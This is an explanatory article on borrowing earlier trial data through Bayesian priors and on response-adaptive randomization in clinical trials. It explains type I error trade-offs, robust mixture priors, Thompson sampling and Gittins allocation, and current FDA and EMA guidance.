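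Raising the posterior threshold to about 0.992 restores a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent. But the trial then succeeds only if *x̄* exceeds 0.196, exactly as in the test without the prior. The higher threshold cancels the prior's effect, and power returns to 85 per cent.

### Why cleverer borrowing can't avoid this

Statisticians call the use of earlier data "borrowing". Some methods borrow less when the old and new data disagree. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that in most standard settings even these methods can't both raise power when the prior is right and prevent false positives when it is wrong.

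The earlier data are already fixed when the new trial begins, so any success rule amounts to a list of new results that would count as a success. In many common trials, one of the lists with a false-positive rate of at most 2.5 per cent has the highest power for every possible benefit. This list is called the uniformly most powerful test. A rule that borrows from the earlier data under the same false-positive limit is also one of these lists, so its power can't be higher.

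The proof covers one-sided tests of a single success rate, or of a mean when the variance is known. A slightly weaker version, limited to unbiased tests, covers comparisons of two groups' success rates. Borrowing could increase power if the earlier data also counted as random and came from the same distribution as the new data, but that would mean treating both trials as one.

### Discounting the earlier evidence

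A designer can still choose how much to borrow. A power prior raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power δ between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta) \propto L(\theta;\text{earlier data})^{\delta}\,\pi(\theta),$$

where π is the prior before either trial. This is tempering applied only to the old data, and the discount stays the same whatever the new trial finds.

If there are several earlier trials, a designer can use a meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior. It estimates how much the effect varied between those trials and predicts the effect in the next one, so it is wider when the trials disagree. A robust MAP prior adds a vague component in case the new trial is unlike the others. If the informative component starts with weight *w*, and the two components gave the new data probabilities *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub>, its weight afterwards is

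$$\tilde w = \frac{w\,m_1}{w\,m_1 + (1-w)\,m_0}.$$

New data that the earlier trials predicted badly therefore reduce the borrowing automatically.

In the 100-patient example, take a mixture that starts with half its weight on the earlier trial and half on a vague prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, worth a single patient. The last column below shows what would happen if the earlier 25 patients had shown an average effect of 1.0 instead of 0.3:

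| Prior | Power if the true effect is 0.3 | False-positive rate, earlier effect 0.3 | False-positive rate, earlier effect 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 85% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Power prior, δ = 0.5 | 90% | 4.4% | 20% |
| Robust mixture | 92% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Full borrowing | 94% | 7.5% | 62% |

(The power column assumes an earlier effect of 0.3.)

The mixture protects very well against an earlier result that was very wrong, but much less against one that was moderately wrong, because the error is harder to detect in the new data. If the new patients' average effect is exactly zero, the weight on the earlier trial rises from 50 to 65 per cent, because the vague prior spreads its probability so widely that it made a result of zero even less likely than the earlier trial did. An average of −0.3 would cut the weight to 11 per cent.

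Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues compared several methods in an example trial with 40 children. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults had responded to the treatment. The children's trial succeeds if the posterior probability that more than 20 per cent of such children respond is at least 0.95. One method, the adaptive power prior, estimates δ, the weight given to the adult data, from how well the children's results agree with the adults'. Another, a hierarchical model, treats the two response rates as draws from a common distribution.

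| Use of the adult data | Posterior probability with 11 responders | With 12 responders | Responders needed | False-positive rate | Threshold that restores 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.880 | 0.938 | 13 | 4.3% | 0.95 |
| Power prior, δ = 0.5 | 0.942 | 0.969 | 12 | 8.8% | 0.97 |
| Adaptive power prior | 0.971 | 0.984 | 11 | 16% | 0.99 |
| Robust mixture | 0.957 | 0.977 | 11 | 16% | 0.98 |
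| Hierarchical model | 0.923 | 0.959 | 12 | 8.8% | 0.97 |

(The paper's text gives 12 responders for the mixture, but the posterior probabilities it reports imply 11.)

The adaptive power prior was no more cautious than the fixed one. It used the adult data in full whenever between 9 and 16 children responded, and some of those results are quite likely if the true response rate is 20 per cent. Once error control is restored, every method in the table again requires 13 responders, as the theorem implies.

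How much to discount earlier studies is partly a medical question. The key practical difficulty, according to the tutorial review *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, is judging how similar those studies are to the new trial. For example, results for a medical device can change with a new version of the device or with the training of the physicians who use it.

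### Is a low false-positive rate the right aim?

Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues conclude that trials that use earlier evidence have to give up strict control of the type I error rate, but they don't advise trials to ignore that evidence. Harrell gives the main argument for giving up strict control in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*. The type I error rate is the chance of a positive result if the drug does nothing, whereas a doctor would want to know the chance that the drug does nothing after a positive result.

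The difference can be large. Suppose the effects of drugs like the one in the 100-patient trial really do follow the company's prior. About 7 per cent of these drugs are then useless or harmful. With full borrowing, only about 0.2 per cent of successful trials would involve one of those drugs, and the trials would miss 19 per cent of the effective drugs instead of 27 per cent. The false-positive rate, averaged over the useless and harmful drugs, would be 2.4 per cent. The Historical Data SIG (2025), a group of statisticians who study borrowing, similarly points out in a poster that the average type I error rate stays under control if the same prior is used to analyse the trial and to average the errors.

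This defence depends on the prior, which may be wrong. If nine in ten such drugs have no effect and the rest have an effect of 0.3, 42 per cent of successful trials with full borrowing are false positives, compared with 21 per cent without borrowing. The FDA therefore distinguishes the analysis prior, which the trial uses, from design priors, which generate the effects in simulations. It recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones. The type I error rate is also practical because a company and a regulator can agree on it without agreeing on how many drugs work.

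In TIGRIS, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis called PMX, researchers planned to use an informative prior from an earlier trial, EUPHRATES. They would conclude that PMX helps if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 95 per cent. In *Bayesian methods*, they acknowledge that if PMX has no effect, the chance of a false positive is above 5 per cent. They rejected a stricter threshold, such as 99 per cent, because it would cancel the gain in power from the prior. They argue that objecting to the higher error rate amounts to objecting to the prior, so the debate should be about whether EUPHRATES is a credible guide.

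A prior-sensitivity analysis informs that debate by repeating the final calculation with other reasonable priors. If the 100 patients in the earlier example have an average effect of 0.16, the posterior probability of a benefit is 0.982 with full borrowing, 0.974 with the robust mixture, 0.969 with δ = 0.5 and 0.945 with no borrowing. Only full borrowing passes the 0.975 threshold. The tipping point is 18 patients, the least that the earlier evidence must count for if the trial is to succeed. A reader who thinks the two trials were too different to justify that much borrowing should not accept the result. With an average effect of 0.25, all four analyses would succeed and the dispute about the prior would hardly matter.

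### When the trial allocates patients like a bandit

With response-adaptive randomization, the prior can affect which data researchers collect, as well as how they interpret them. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, simulated several allocation rules with uniform priors. In their two-arm trial, 30 per cent of patients recover on the control treatment and 50 per cent on the new one. Their four-arm trial adds two experimental treatments that are no better than the control.

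| Allocation rule | Power, two arms | Successes among 148 patients | Power, four arms | Successes among 423 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 81% | 59 | 81% | 148 |
| Thompson sampling | 80% | 65 | 88% | 172 |
| Highest posterior mean | 23% | 68 | 21% | 185 |
| Gittins index | 36% | 70 | 43% | 198 |
| Controlled Gittins | not tested | not tested | 93% | 182 |
| Best treatment for everyone | – | 74 | – | 212 |

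In the two-arm trial, the Gittins rule, whose regret is low over a long horizon, produced 11 more successful outcomes than equal randomization. It nearly always favoured the better treatment, but on average only 19 of the 148 patients received the control, too few to show that the treatment was better.

The evidence was also biased, because a treatment that the rule drops after bad luck keeps its misleadingly low average. The control's observed success rate averaged 23 per cent instead of the true 30, so the new treatment appeared better by 27 percentage points instead of 20. Incomplete learning here distorts the published result as well as affecting which treatment patients receive.

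Whether the extra successes are worth the lost power depends on how many people will need the treatment later. Suppose future patients receive the new treatment only if the trial succeeds. The Gittins rule makes the trial 44.5 percentage points less likely to succeed than equal randomization does, which lowers each future patient's chance of a successful outcome by about 9 percentage points on average. With about 124 future patients, this loss cancels the extra successes within the trial. Equal randomization is therefore clearly better for a common disease. For a very rare disease, most of the patients who will ever benefit may be in the trial, and Villar and colleagues argue that this makes putting them first easier to defend.

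Thompson sampling did better on statistical power partly because Villar and colleagues used a cautious version. It assigns patients in proportion to each treatment's probability of being best, raised to an exponent that grows from 0 to 0.5 during the trial. Halfway through a two-arm trial, a treatment with a 90 per cent probability of being best goes to only 63 per cent of new patients. In the four-arm trial, this version even had higher power than equal randomization, because it moved patients from the ineffective experimental treatments to the effective one while still giving many patients the control.

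The controlled Gittins design protects the comparison with the control by giving the control to one patient in four. It uses the Gittins index to allocate the other patients among the experimental treatments. This design gives up some successes in the trial, but it had the highest power of any rule in the table. It should also limit the harm from a wrong prior, because the prior does not affect how many patients receive the control. However, too few patients could still receive an experimental treatment that the prior undervalues.

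A smaller trial, meant to represent a rare disease, had 80 patients and four arms with success rates from 30 to 60 per cent. Equal randomization had 30 per cent power and produced 36 successes, the Gittins rule had 0.2 per cent power and produced 42, and the controlled version had 35 per cent power and produced 38. The Gittins rule and its controlled version also need each patient's outcome before the next patient enrols, which rules them out for many diseases. Because the Gittins rule is deterministic, someone could predict the next allocation and choose which patient to enrol based on it.

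### Uneven allocation between equal treatments

False-positive rates concern trials where the treatments are equally good, a case in which Thompson sampling's allocations can vary widely between runs. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, simulated two arms with identical success rates for 10,000 rounds and repeated the experiment 20,000 times. UCB played each arm about half the time in most runs, while Thompson sampling gave the first arm anywhere from almost none of the plays to almost all of them.

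They call this "incomplete learning", although no reward is lost when the arms are equal. It probably happens because chance differences between the arms' averages are about as large as the posterior's uncertainty, however long the sampler runs. An early lead can therefore keep one arm's probability of being best high for a long time. UCB's exploration bonus exceeds these chance differences by a factor that grows slowly with time, so an arm that falls behind soon gets more plays.

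The uneven split of patients between treatments also affects the final statistical test. In another simulation, Kalvit and Zeevi compared an arm that always pays 0.5 with one that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The usual test compares the second arm's average with 0.5 and assumes that chance errors follow a normal distribution. The errors were approximately normal under UCB but clearly not under Thompson sampling. When the errors are not normal, a standard test's actual error rate can be higher or lower than its stated rate.

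In Villar and colleagues' two-arm trial, the standard test at a nominal 5 per cent level had a false-positive rate of 6.6 per cent with Thompson sampling and 5.2 per cent with equal randomization. Designers can correct this modest error by simulating the whole design and adjusting the test's cutoff. Kalvit and Zeevi warn that inference may remain unreliable even with unlimited data, so enrolling more patients would not necessarily fix the problem.

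### What regulators require

FDA's guidance allows different error standards for different Bayesian trials. If a company uses Bayesian methods for a complicated adaptive design, or starts from a prior with no relevant outside evidence, the guidance suggests a success threshold that keeps the overall type I error rate at a conventional level, typically 2.5 per cent for a one-sided test. If the prior incorporates earlier evidence, the company and FDA can agree to waive this limit. They can then judge the posterior probability directly, or set the threshold by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

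A company that takes the second route has to justify its prior in detail before the trial. FDA asks for all the relevant evidence, including unfavourable studies, and for an explanation of why any source was left out. The company should also report the prior's effective sample size (the number of patients its information is worth) and plan sensitivity analyses with different amounts of borrowing from the earlier evidence.

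The paediatric case shows why the effective sample size matters. Suppose 1,000 adults had an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and a trial of 100 children used that result at full weight. The trial would succeed unless the children's average effect were below −2.35 standard deviations, so their data would hardly matter. The FDA makes the same point without these numbers and recommends discounting the adult evidence.

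The guidance advises against using the increase in type I error to measure how much a trial borrows. One reason is that it's inconsistent to judge a prior that assumes a benefit by what happens when there is none. Another is that adaptive methods borrow less when the observed effect is close to zero. This second reason doesn't always hold, since the robust mixture in the 100-patient example gave the earlier trial more weight after an average effect of zero. FDA still wants companies to simulate conflicts between the prior and the data, including the case where the drug has no effect, so reviewers will see how often a useless drug would succeed.

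FDA has already accepted borrowing. In 2022 it approved REBYOTA, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections, after a phase 3 trial whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier phase 2 trial.

The guidance is a non-binding draft that FDA labels "Not for implementation". FDA set a deadline of 13 March 2026 for comments it would consider before starting on the final version (Federal Register, 2026). *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that companies asked FDA to make clear that Bayesian methods are not only for children's medicines and rare diseases. CITI Program's *Navigating the FDA Bayesian Draft Guidance*, a listing for an FDA event on 14 October 2026, still called the guidance a draft.

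The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is at an earlier stage. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) leaves open how to deal with the lack of type I error control under borrowing and which other error measures might be acceptable. EMA plans to publish a draft of its position in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.
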